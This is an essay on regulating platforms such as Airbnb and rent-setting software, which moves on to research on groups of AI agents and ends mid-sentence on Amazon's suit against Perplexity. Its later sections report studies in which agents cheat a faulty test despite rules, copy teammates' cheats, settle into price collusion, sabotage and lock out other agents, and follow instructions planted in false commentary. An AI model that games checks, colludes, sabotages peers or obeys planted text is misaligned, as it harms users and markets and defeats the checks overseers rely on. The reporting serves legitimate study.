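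Regulators can aim limits on use at the harm itself. The freeway ban stopped the dangerous driving and left Waymo's other rides alone. New York's limit on empty cars also targeted the harm, since empty driving benefits nobody, but it was struck down because the city couldn't justify the number it chose. To enforce such a limit, a regulator needs the company's own records, and it has to consider how the company might comply. A company with human drivers can meet the limit by locking them out, which takes away working hours. A driverless fleet has no drivers to lock out, so a limit on empty driving would cost the company money without reducing anyone's hours.

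Charging per trip raises money and lets the company decide which trips are worth the charge. Since February 2019, New York State has added $2.75 to most ride-hailing trips that start in, end in or pass through Manhattan south of 96th Street, and since January 2025 a toll has added another $1.50 to trips in the most congested part. These charges bring in nothing from a car that circles empty for an hour, though it takes up as much road as a car that brings in $8.50 by making two trips subject to both charges.

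A charge for time spent in the area would correct this. At 10 cents a minute, each car would be charged $6 an hour. The charge matters more for driverless cars, because an idle human driver loses time they could spend earning money, while an idle Waymo uses some electricity, and circling may be cheaper than parking. It is the best of these measures for congestion, as long as the city can set it close to the harm a car does. It would be useless against a fault like the ones on the freeways, since driving into a construction crew is unacceptable at any price.

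## Working out who pays: users, firms, platforms and bystanders

The party a rule names often passes part of the cost to someone else. New York's pay rule applied to Uber and Lyft, which responded by locking drivers out of their apps. When Leonia closed its streets to commuters, the town's florist lost customers. To work out who will pay, a regulator has to consider who can leave or charge more, as well as who must obey the rule.

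### How a cost moves

Take again a city that charges a platform $10 for every night in a holiday flat, and suppose this time that the platform passes on the whole charge. Hosts and guests then split it. Guests book 20 fewer nights a week for every $1 that the price rises. Hosts offer only 5 fewer nights for every $1 that their payout falls, because a flat full of tourist furniture would otherwise stand empty. The nights booked and the nights offered have to fall by the same number. If guests pay *g* dollars more and hosts receive 10 − *g* dollars less, then

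20*g* = 5(10 − *g*)

This gives *g* = 2, so hosts lose $8 a night. A year later, hosts have had time to look for ordinary tenants, and they withdraw 30 nights for every dollar they lose. The equation is then 20*g* = 30(10 − *g*), so guests pay $6 of the $10. In general, the guests' share is *s*/(*s* + *d*), where *s* is the number of nights hosts withdraw per dollar lost and *d* is the number guests cancel per extra dollar paid. The split doesn't depend on which side the law charges.

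A fine for past conduct is harder to pass on. In the earlier example, the landlord with 100 apartments would have lost money by raising the rent $20. A $1 million fine doesn't change that, because the landlord owes the same amount whatever the rent is now. This assumes the rent was already at its most profitable level. A landlord who had kept rents low out of kindness or inattention might now raise them. If all landlords expect to pay such fines every year, the fines become a running cost, and tenants will bear some of it.

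### Fines on owners and managers

In July 2026 a Paris court fined the owner of four flats €220,000 for renting them to tourists without permission, and fined the service that managed them the same amount. Hitzemann (2026) reports in *Rekord-Strafe* that, according to the city, the flats brought in more than €410,000 between 2022 and 2024. The flats were still on Airbnb in early June, while the court was hearing the case.

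The owner's fine is about half of those takings, but it is better compared with what she gained by breaking the rules. If ordinary tenants would have paid €2,000 a month for each flat, she would have received €288,000 over the same three years. Her extra income was then around €122,000 before she paid the manager, so the fine probably exceeded it.

The manager's fine is much heavier relative to what it earned. If the service kept 20% of the takings, it made about €82,000 from these flats over the three years. The maximum fine for such companies was €50,000 until the 2024 Echaniz-Le Meur law allowed the court to go further. The court reasoned that a professional should know the rules. A manager with dozens of clients now has a strong reason to ask each of them for a permit, which makes it a small gatekeeper even though the city gave it no registry to check.

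Another Paris owner has to pay €110,000, of which €100,000 is for illegally renting out a flat in the 8th arrondissement and €10,000 is for refusing to give the city documents. According to InternetUA's *У Парижі посилили боротьбу з нелегальною орендою житла через Airbnb* (2026), Airbnb told the court that tourists stayed there for 351 nights in 2025 and 202 nights between January and July 2026. The €100,000 therefore comes to about €181 a night. An owner gains little by withholding documents when the platform's records are available.

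These judgments are large, but few owners face one. Fines in Paris totaled €2.4 million in 2025, up from €1.3 million the year before, according to Rental Scale-Up's *Nearly €1M in Paris Airbnb Fines in Three Months* (2026). The city thinks there are about 25,000 illegal short-term rentals, so the 2025 fines averaged €96 for each. The total was rising in 2026, partly because of a fine of nearly €600,000 on the owners of a former social housing building. Bidard's *Paris continues Airbnb crackdown with €600k fine* describes it as the largest yet for landlords. Even several times €96 a year would be a minor expense for an owner who earns hundreds of euros more each month by renting to tourists.

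Some of the hosts Paris catches are not running a business. The Connexion's *Paris student faces €20,000 Airbnb fine after renting out flat* describes a woman who let her home for 253 nights in 2019, during an internship in Amsterdam, and for 152 nights in 2020, when she went to London to study. The limit was then 120 nights a year. Hosts could exceed it while away on a professional obligation, but the court ruled that an internship did not count. The fine comes to about €121 for each night over the limit, not much less per night than the owner in the 8th arrondissement has to pay.

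Brussels has collected smaller sums from far more owners. The Brussels Times' *Brussels collects €6 million in fines from illegal Airbnb rentals* (2026) reports that inspections in 2025 and 2026 had brought in at least €5 million and would probably bring in €6 million or more by the end of the year. Owners of unregistered properties paid €1,000 each plus unpaid tourist tax. The tax office could find them because a 2022 ruling required Airbnb to share its customers' details, after a legal battle that reached the EU's Court of Justice.

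Who pays the tourist tax depends partly on when it is collected. The tax is €5 a night for most properties, and an owner who had registered could have added at least part of it to the guests' bill. But an owner who receives the demand two years later can't pass it on to guests who have left. The tax office also assumed that each property was full all year unless the owner proved otherwise. At €5 a night, that comes to €1,825 a year, almost twice the fine.

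### Landlords pay before the software company does

Landlords have so far paid more than RealPage to settle claims over its rent-setting software. In October 2025, Greystar, the largest American apartment manager, and 25 other companies agreed to pay more than $141 million to settle tenants' antitrust claims, including $50 million from Greystar. RealPage was not part of that deal, and its settlement with the Justice Department a month later required changes to its product but no payment.

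Tenants began suing under the city bans in the summer of 2026. Morgan Lewis lists seven cases, including one brought by the city of Providence, Rhode Island. All seven name a landlord or manager as a defendant, and three also name RealPage. Landlords and managers are named more often partly because of the ordinances, since San Francisco's lets tenants sue only landlords. Another reason is that tenants know their landlord's name from the lease, and the antitrust litigation has already produced evidence of which companies used the software.

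The landlord also received most of the $90,000 a year that tenants overpaid in the earlier example of a 300-apartment building, while RealPage received only its fee. However, some of the defendants manage buildings for other owners. A manager that earns 3% of the rent would have received $2,700 of the $90,000, while the maximum penalty in San Francisco for the same building is $3.6 million. Whether the manager or the owner pays that penalty depends on their contract, which the tenants never see.

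None of this helps tenants in neighboring buildings whose landlords did not use the software. If their rents rose because rents around them did, as the White House economists believed, their own landlord has broken no rule. In cities that let anyone harmed bring a case, they could try to sue the landlords who did use the software, but they would have to prove how much of their rent was due to it.

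### Suits that name the platform

Fines on Airbnb itself are larger but rarer. A Paris court ordered the company to pay €8 million in 2021 because more than 1,000 listings had no registration number (Silicon Republic, *Airbnb fined €8m by Paris court*, 2021). Spain fined it €64 million in December 2025 over unlicensed rentals. Both sums are small next to Airbnb's 2024 revenue of $11.1 billion, and the company can't easily recover them by charging hosts more if its fees are already at their most profitable level.

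In June 2026, Chicago sued both Airbnb and one of its hosts, a company called SlumberStay. The city says SlumberStay obtained a hotel license for one high-rise in 2021 and then used that license number for apartments elsewhere. By April 2026, 167 scattered units carried the number, according to Whalen (2026), *Chicago sues Airbnb and host who allegedly violated short-term rental ordinance*. In March and April, the company allegedly rented out more than 500 unregistered units, with bookings worth over $1 million each month. Airbnb has 5,000 to 6,000 units available in Chicago in a given month, so if the city is right, one host accounted for almost a tenth of them.

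Chicago had already given the host nearly 200 citations in two years, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago sues Airbnb, host over alleged illegal rentals*, which relies on the city's press release. The citations evidently didn't stop the rentals. Officials say they met Airbnb several times in 2024 and 2025 and asked it to compare addresses with the city's registry through a data portal, but Airbnb refused. The city now wants both defendants to give up their profits and pay fines of $3,000 and $10,000 a day.

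A fine of that size would change Airbnb's calculation. If the company keeps 15% of each booking, it earns $150,000 from $1 million of bookings, while a fine of $10,000 a day comes to $300,000 a month. These are still one side's allegations, and Whalen got no comment from either defendant. But a platform can find a single license number listed at 167 addresses with one search of its own records, while an inspector would have to go door to door.

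A city may still need to sue owners after it wins against a platform. Santa Monica has banned bookings of unlicensed homes since 2017 and won its case against Airbnb in 2019. In January 2026 it sued a group of landlords for allegedly turning at least 62 rent-controlled apartments into short-term rentals on Airbnb (City of Santa Monica's *City files lawsuit against serial short-term rental violator* (2026)).

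### Los Angeles v. Airbnb

In Chicago, Airbnb allegedly failed to check its hosts. Los Angeles makes the stronger claim that Airbnb's own software broke the law.

Wildfires in January 2025 destroyed or damaged more than 16,000 structures in the Los Angeles area, and many people needed somewhere to stay at once. The governor declared an emergency on January 7, which triggered a state law that bars sellers from raising the price of essentials, including rental housing, by more than 10%. According to the Los Angeles City Attorney's *LA City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto Files Lawsuit Against Airbnb* (2025), prices rose by more than that at at least 2,000 Airbnb properties in the city, and possibly at more than 3,000. The city later put the number at 2,600 or more.

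Airbnb's Smart Pricing tool adjusts the nightly rate to demand for hosts who switch it on. Software like this would respond to demand from families who have lost their homes just as it would to demand from a crowd arriving for a football final. Insurance Journal (2025) reports the city's claim that the price increases came between January 7 and 17, before Airbnb disabled the tool in Los Angeles and Ventura counties. Thousands of hosts could have raised their prices by leaving the tool on, without intending to profit from the fires.

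Airbnb's lawyers argued that no earlier case obliges the company to "police" prices that hosts set with an optional tool (Varona, *Airbnb Seeks Toss Of Calif.'s Wildfire Price-Gouging Suit*, 2026). Airbnb also says that hosts who try to charge more than 10% above their earlier rates get an error message, and that California's attorney general has praised its efforts (MyNewsLA, *LA City Lawsuit VS AirBnb Moves Forward*, 2026).

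In June 2026 Judge Robert Broadbelt let the city's case against Airbnb go ahead. At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a violation, so Airbnb can still win on the facts. *What Airbnb's LA Fires Price Gouging Lawsuit Means for STR Investors* (Lane, 2026) reports that the judge treated Airbnb's power to switch Smart Pricing off in an emergency as support for the claim that it controls the prices. *Airbnb Must Face LA Lawsuit Alleging Price Gouging During 2025 Wildfires* (Stempel, 2026) reports that he also found the city's claims stand even if hosts set the prices, because Airbnb advertised them and charged the guests.

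The two grounds lead to quite different rules. If Airbnb is liable only when its software chose the price, it can protect itself by building the legal cap into the tool. If it is liable for advertising and charging, it is also responsible for every unlawful price that a host types in by hand. That duty is much heavier, but Airbnb seems able to meet it, since it knows what each home cost the week before and says that it already blocks such increases. If the error message had worked from the first day, though, it is hard to see how 2,600 listings could have exceeded the cap, unless the city and Airbnb measure the increase from different prices.

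The likely penalties are small for Airbnb. At the maximum of $2,500 per violation and one violation per property, 2,600 properties come to $6.5 million, or about five hours of the company's revenue. The total would be higher if the court counted each booking separately. Los Angeles also wants refunds for guests. Suppose a home's price rose from $200 to $300 a night when the cap allowed $220. The guest overpaid by $80 a night. If Airbnb's fee is 15%, it received $12 of that and the host received $68. If a court made Airbnb refund the full $80, the host would keep $68 from an illegal price unless Airbnb deducted it from later payouts, which it could easily do because it handles the money.

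It was clear who should pay in Los Angeles's case against Blueground, which rents out furnished apartments in its own name and so both set the price and kept the money. The City Attorney's *City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto Recovers Full Restitution for Fire Survivors* (2026) announces full refunds to tenants plus $1.2 million for the city and county.

An economist might object that the cap reduces the supply of housing, because high prices persuade people to rent out a spare room for a few weeks and fewer will do so under a 10% limit. Evacuees who find a home then pay less, but the cap harms those who find nothing. The objection is weaker for the first ten days, when few people could have got a room ready, and becomes stronger over the months for which officials kept extending the emergency.

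### Legal targets and actual losers

| Measure | Legal target | Who has paid or faces a suit | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonia's street closures | Drivers from outside | Apparently nobody | Drivers, local shops, probably some Englewood residents |
| New York's driver pay rule | Uber and Lyft | Both companies, through higher pay | The companies, and drivers who lost working hours |
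| New York's Local Law 18 | Platforms and hosts | A small number of hosts | Former hosts, Airbnb, and probably travelers through hotel prices |
| Paris rental rules | Owners, managers and platforms | Owners, one manager, Airbnb in 2021 | Mostly the parties fined |
| Brussels registration and tax | Owners | Owners, at least €5 million | Owners |
| Chicago rental rules | Hosts and platforms | SlumberStay and Airbnb | Undecided |
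| City bans on rent software | Landlords and, in most cities, vendors | Landlords or managers in seven suits, RealPage in three | Undecided |
| California's emergency price cap | Sellers; perhaps platforms | Blueground has paid; Airbnb faces a suit | Evacuees, until somebody refunds them |

Penalties for past conduct have mostly stayed with the party the court named. The costs that reached florists, drivers and hotel guests came from rules about future conduct, because people could still change their behavior in response to those rules. This pattern fits the theory, but nobody seems to have checked whether fined owners in Paris or Brussels raised their prices afterwards.

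### Why bind the platform

A platform can often prevent the harm more easily than anyone else. It has records of all its users' choices, so it can notice when one license number appears on 167 homes, or when one flat has been let for 351 nights in a year. Paris can deal with a handful of platforms instead of finding 25,000 owners. When a platform changes something, the change reaches everybody it serves. Airbnb switched off Smart Pricing across two counties, while inspectors would have had to persuade thousands of hosts one at a time.

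Platforms are easy to find, but they can fight regulation in court in ways that a host with one flat rarely does. Brussels needed a ruling from the EU's highest court before it got its data. The Brussels Times' *EU wants to help cities get tougher on Airbnb* (2026) reports that platforms' lawsuits have discouraged some municipalities from regulating at all. A paper published by the French Assemblée nationale also criticizes litigants for systematically using EU law to defeat local rules and free platforms from responsibility.

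Legal immunity is the platforms' main defense. In the United States it comes from Section 230, which Airbnb cited again in its 2025 suit against New Orleans, according to Fortune (2025). An appeals court nevertheless upheld the city's rule on bookings. The European equivalent protects companies that merely store what users post and don't know that it is illegal. On January 7, 2026, France's highest civil court held that Airbnb did not qualify for the French version of this protection. According to Clifford Chance's *Platform liability in Europe* (2026), the court reasoned that Airbnb gives hosts binding instructions, influences their behavior through search rankings and quality labels, handles payments and imposes standard cancellation terms.

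The two French cases concerned tenants who sublet their homes without permission, and their landlords wanted Airbnb to help repay the proceeds. In one case, lower courts ordered the tenant and Airbnb to pay €58,000, later reduced to about €32,400. The highest court sent both cases back, so no amount is final. Two months earlier, a Paris court had reached the opposite conclusion in a similar dispute because Airbnb had taken the listing down within days of hearing about it.

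Clifford Chance object that a platform can't tell from a listing whether the lease forbids subletting, and that EU law bans any general duty to monitor users. This is convincing for leases, which platforms don't normally see. It is much less convincing for a missing registration number, which Clifford Chance accept could count as a sign that the platform ought to have known. The objection also fits prices poorly. When the EU's Court of Justice compared Airbnb with Uber in 2019, it treated Airbnb more leniently partly because the company did not determine rents. That distinction will be harder to defend if Los Angeles proves its claims about Smart Pricing.

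Another common objection is that a platform will pass the cost to its users, which is true of continuing duties but mostly not of fines for past violations. If checking a registry costs 50 cents a booking, guests and hosts will pay most of it between them, though 50 cents is a low price for a working system. A fine for a past violation doesn't change which price earns the platform the most, just as a fined landlord can't profitably raise the rent.

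Cities should worry more about platforms turning away lawful hosts because they can't tell who is lawful. Suppose a platform earns $60 on a booking and risks a $1,500 fine if the host is illegal. The booking loses money on average once the chance of a fine exceeds 4% (60/1,500), so a cautious platform would turn away a group of hosts even if 95% of them were lawful. If the fine were $180, three times the fee, it would accept a risk of up to one third. Heavy fines therefore work best where the city tells platforms whether each host is lawful, as New York does through its registry. Without that information, platforms have to guess, and their own checks may be poor. Los Angeles alleges that Airbnb displayed "verified" labels for hosts with false identities and for addresses that don't exist.

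A host who is blocked by mistake can lose more than one who is fined. Los Angeles estimates that Airbnb has 80% of the local short-term rental market, so losing access to the platform can end a small business. The student in Paris could at least explain her internship to a court, while a blocked host may have only a customer service form. The European Commission's proposal of September 2026 would spare owners who occasionally rent out their main home, but somebody still has to decide whether a listing is the owner's main home. Cities can reduce the risk by making that decision themselves and letting hosts appeal it, so that the platform only has to carry it out.

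## Measuring how AI agents behave in groups

If Los Angeles is right about Smart Pricing, thousands of hosts raised their prices during the fires because they had all switched on the same tool. AI agents could produce the same uniform behavior in many more kinds of decisions. Most of them run on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to follow written instructions. Many people's agents share the same few models, so an agent that books, buys or sells for one person may choose much as a million others do. Researchers have begun to measure this by putting groups of agents into simple games.

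### Two roads and one warning

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents commuted every day by one of two identical roads. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents on that road, so it lasted 60 minutes if they split evenly and 100 if they all chose the same road. All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and could not communicate with each other. Each agent's instructions included the rules, its own trips from the last five days, a message sent to every agent, and a request to consider how others might react to that message.

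The researchers compared four versions of the message, with ten runs of 60 days for each.

| Daily message | Typical trip (minutes) | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | Nearly all changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 | About two-thirds changed roads each day |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 | Split about 63 to 37 on average |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers might follow it | 95 | About 96% stayed on one road |

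If each agent had tossed a coin, the average would have been 60.8 minutes, better than with any of the messages.

The one-sentence warning predicted that many drivers would switch to the emptier road, which might then become congested. The agents stayed away from that road, so the prediction was wrong, and the next day they got the same warning. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, the crowded trip takes 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched would be the fourth on the emptier road and would need only 26.4 minutes. Few switched, and when the researchers extended the ten runs to 100 days, none of the groups recovered.

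Ordinary traffic corrects itself to some extent, because drivers keep switching as long as it saves them time. Here that process failed completely.

Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20, where unwarned agents saw yesterday's travel times instead, the average trip took 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five warned and 95 with all 20 warned. About 70% of the agents that see the travel times choose the emptier road, but only about 4% of warned agents do. If a share *w* of the group is warned, the share choosing the emptier road is 0.70(1 − *w*) + 0.04*w*, which is one half when *w* is about 0.3. Sending everyone the same advice can therefore be worse than deliberately varying it.

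The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. The warning also pushed agents running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash away from the emptier road, but it added only about three and five minutes to their trips, respectively, and neither group got stuck on one road. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before it answered cut the average trip under the warning from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. However, newer models with more reasoning do not reliably solve the problem. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck in all ten of its runs, including the five in which it received the tip without the warning.

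### People in the same game

The researchers also recruited 240 people online, in twelve groups of 20. Their trips averaged 62 minutes whether they got the travel times or the tip and warning, the average expected if everyone in a group that size chose by coin toss. But individuals had consistent habits throughout the game, with some usually following the tip and others usually avoiding it. Of the 120 people who got the warning, only 11 followed the tip on fewer than a tenth of the days, compared with 98 of 100 agents. The people's different habits probably canceled out, though the experiment can't prove that this kept the roads balanced.

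Another 240 people shared the roads with agents, and everyone got the warning.

| Group of 20 | People's average trip (minutes) | Agents' average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 people, 5 agents | 61 | 61 |
| 10 people, 10 agents | 57 | 67 |
| 5 people, 15 agents | 44 | 80 |

When all 15 agents take the same road, their trip lasts 20 + 80 × 15/20 = 80 minutes, while five people on the other road need only 40. In the groups with 15 agents, people gradually learned to take the emptier road, choosing it 62% of the time in the first few days and 95% of the time in the last ten. Five people were too few to balance the two roads, but their choices still helped everyone. The group average was 71 minutes, against about 96 in groups made up only of agents.

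Shortcut traffic usually harms bystanders, while the drivers who follow the app save time. In this game, the harm fell on the agents' side, and the people without agents gained. But no real user lost any time, and a commuter whose assistant added half an hour to every trip would presumably stop using it. The game also doesn't include residents who live beside the crowded road.

### Why copies of a model choose alike

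When New York blocked short-term rentals of unregistered homes, owners reacted in several ways, presumably because they had different mortgages, plans and attitudes to risk. By contrast, copies of one AI model differ only in their instructions and the information they have received.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often pairs gave the same answer to questions with many valid answers, such as naming a city. The study paired people with people and each of 16 models with a copy of itself. When pairs earned a reward for giving the same answer, the models matched 72% of the time and people 31%. When the reward was for giving different answers, the models matched 27% of the time and people 4%. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies did, but showed the same pattern. Telling a model to list many answers and pick one at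 random made it better at giving different answers, as did raising the setting that controls how random its text is. People were still better at this than the models.

When a resource is scarce, people usually do better by choosing differently from one another. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents shared a computer system that could run only a limited number of jobs. They had no way to coordinate and flooded the system, which in one run accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. In another experiment, 30 agents started a programming project at the same moment, and 18 gave their separate versions of the code the same name.

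Adding more agents doesn't average out errors that they share. Suppose each agent's error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ. The variance of the average error of *N* agents is then

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*N*

The second term shrinks as the group grows, but the first doesn't. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) had seven models make trading decisions in 64 invented situations and measured the variance in their decisions that the gap between price and true value did not explain. This variance was 0.021 for a single model, of which averaging can't remove 0.010, so ρ was about one half. Averaging over ten agents would reduce the variance to about 0.011, and averaging over ten thousand would reduce it only to 0.010. If their errors were independent, ten agents would be enough to reduce it to 0.002.

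More capable models made more similar errors, and coming from the same company made no clear difference. Having several suppliers may therefore not be a reliable source of variety, though Ballestero and colleagues' results suggest that it provides some. The similarity in errors doesn't prove that better models make a market riskier, because they may also make smaller errors.

Similar behavior among agents can also be useful. In a simulated market, prices tracked the true value more closely as Ross and colleagues replaced random traders with language models. Then they gave every agent the same false commentary, which put the stock's value 25% to 30% below what the data showed. With only language models trading, the pricing error rose to five to seven times that of the random traders. The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower figure, so part of the error came from agents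 following instructions. An agent that reads the news for its user could encounter similar text.

### Whether more capable agents do better

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource, such as a set of charging points, that could serve between one and six of them. Groups that combined different models with learning from experience overloaded the resource more often than the simplest group did when it could serve fewer than about half of the agents, but almost never overloaded it when it could serve more than about half.

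The paper's title is broader than its findings. The simplest group was a set of coin tosses with odds that Johnson set to match the capacity, so when resources were scarce, the language models did worse than well-chosen randomness. Johnson uses "intelligence" to mean variety, learning and the ability to form groups. The models were tiny, like GPT-2, and he argues that small devices will run models of about this size.

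Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested larger commercial models in a similar game. With four agents and room for two, the larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%, while agents choosing by coin toss would do so in 31.25%. The authors warn that the two sets of runs differed in more than model size. The agents' instructions mattered at least as much as model size. In groups of three agents sharing one place, agents told to be cautious overloaded it in 25% of rounds and agents told to be optimistic in 89%.

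Newer models did better in another of Anthropic's experiments, where the agents could leave each other messages. Three copies of a model were assigned to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. They sabotaged one another's work and locked one another out of the computer. With older models, most of the 120 runs ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, but models of the Mythos class often locked the others out before making peace. Being better at settling open conflicts may not help agents on a road, where they never meet and each choice looks sensible.

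### Prices set by language models

Language models can set prices without the long training that the programs tested by Calvano and colleagues needed. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same simulated market for 300 rounds. They instructed the agents to maximize long-run profit and did not mention cooperating. Prices settled above the competitive level.

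Small changes in the wording of the instructions changed the prices. When the instructions repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability, profits came close to a monopolist's. When they included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. The researchers also reran the game from earlier points after replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose, which shows that such notes affect what the agent does. A landlord could therefore write harmless-looking instructions and get a result that a regulator would object to.

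The main finding also held with the much newer GPT-5.2, but it doesn't hold equally for every model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1. The wording of the instructions had the same kind of effect, but prices were much closer to the competitive level, and with the second version of the instructions they were on average below it. Garra then tested ways to lower prices. A warning in the instructions helped somewhat. Making the agents' profits reflect the damages they could expect to pay brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a competitor that set random prices lowered them further.

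Real competitors would often use different models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets of four firms using four cheap models. The study tested every combination in which all four firms used the same model, two used one model and two another, or each used a different one. Four copies of Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, four of Gemini 72% and four of DeepSeek 24%. Four copies of GPT captured none of it, but only because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that customers left.

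Mixing the models didn't reliably make the market more competitive. Two Claude and two Gemini firms captured 92% of the extra profit, more than either model did alone, while a market with one firm of each model captured about 2%. Testing the models separately would not have predicted these figures. Copies of the same model also behaved alike in Lee's data. In all 220 cases, firms run by Gemini opened at exactly 3.00 and firms run by Claude at exactly 2.50.

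*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports more reassuring results. Its agents raised prices by 36% with three firms, 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program kept prices near the competitive level. Lee's four-firm markets, however, show that four sellers are not always enough to protect customers.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also become alike by copying each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test and told the agents to stop and report a task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could see one another's earlier work, 94% cheated after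 seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the influence of teammates, because the team instructions also said that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. In a fairer comparison, where all agents had that sentence, 44% of lone agents cheated, and adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the rate to 96%. Rejecting cheats only partly protected against more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. They may have taken the cheat as permission, or learned from it how to pass the test.

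Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six others, and planted one cheater in each network. No submission was labeled as accepted by the system. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheats grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings. Warnings can therefore improve a group's behavior as well as worsen it.

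The cheating did not always spread. All 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, the first cheat was usually planted, and every task was a programming problem. Vaid's results are strong evidence that a group can behave far worse than a lone agent, but they don't show how often agents that book flights or negotiate rents would misbehave.

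### How far small games can be trusted

The simulations of navigation apps had to assume how drivers behave, whereas researchers studying AI agents can run the same models that companies sell. But they have to invent the agents' surroundings. In Ezaki and colleagues' work, the roads are identical, the agents learn the travel times immediately, and the instructions ask them to think about other drivers, which may itself encourage them to avoid the emptier road.

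The games probably exaggerate how alike agents will be in ordinary use. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory because real users have different histories and preferences, and their agents will have different instructions. Ballestero and colleagues found that giving the models different personas reduced how often they matched. Ezaki and colleagues did not test a mix of models, which a real road would carry. But a shared message can remove much of this variety. The agents in Ezaki and colleagues' study already had different travel histories, and the warning still put nearly all of them on one road.

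It is also unclear how results from a few agents apply to thousands. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that interaction can create biases that no single model has, and that the outcome doesn't change in proportion to group size. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested groups of 20 to 500 and found the larger ones at least as prone to a bad consensus. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that two or three agents negotiating prices are too few to show how a society of agents would behave. That is a fair objection to using the pricing games as forecasts, but the games can still refute a claim that agents will never keep prices high unless told to.

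The exact figures will soon be out of date, because a single change of model or setting changed the average trip time by 20 minutes or more. But a safety test of one agent on one task would miss most of these effects. In the road game without any message, each agent used both roads about equally often over the 60 days, which looks ideal for a single driver. The trips took 96 minutes because nearly all the agents switched roads on the same days.

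## Writing a rule for fleets of AI agents

Legislators have written few rules about the combined effect of many AI agents, so the owners of websites have mostly had to protect themselves.

### Two papers a month

arXiv is a free server where scientists post papers before journals review them, and volunteers check the submissions. It received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the second figure came with almost 9,000 support tickets. On October 1, 2026 it limited everyone to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced the limit for arXiv and called it a stopgap. Before AI, Boboris explained, people could write only so many papers, and moderators limited the few who went well above that.

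arXiv allows authors to use AI, and one more paper costs a moderator little. The harm came from the total, and it fell on other authors. According to Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, a small proportion of authors took up so much of the moderators' time that good papers by others could wait for days or weeks (Gault (2026)).

arXiv had already tried rules that depend on judging quality, such as a one-year ban for people who submit AI "slop". With a cap, it only has to count. Lindebaum (2026), in *Journals should cap each author’s submissions*, wants journals to do the same, because nobody can police a ban on AI-written text.

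Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October. Submissions had been growing by almost 3% a month for two years and would probably have risen anyway, so the record doesn't prove the cap failed. But a limit per person doesn't limit the total, since about 21,000 people submitting two papers each are enough to reach October's figure. The cap also counts a paper only against the person who uploads it, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns uploading.

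A researcher who works alone can't do that. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, adds that rejected papers count toward it, and that the volunteers' time now determines how much science enters the record. The cap does hurt somebody who finishes four good papers in a month. Before the cap, though, the flood of submissions made other authors wait. Whether their papers now appear sooner would be a better test of the cap than the monthly total.

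### Amazon and the shopping agents

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity has produced the first federal appeals ruling on who is responsible for an agent's visits under the law against hacking. The dispute isn't really about aggregate harm, though, because Amazon objects to even one unauthorized shopping agent.

Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop for its user. In October 2025 Amazon's lawyer demanded that Perplexity stop sending agents covertly into the store (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued a few days later. Insurance Journal reported that Perplexity had accused Amazon of using its market dominance to stifle competition. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to stop for the time being, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). On August 4 the Ninth Circuit threw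 that order out.

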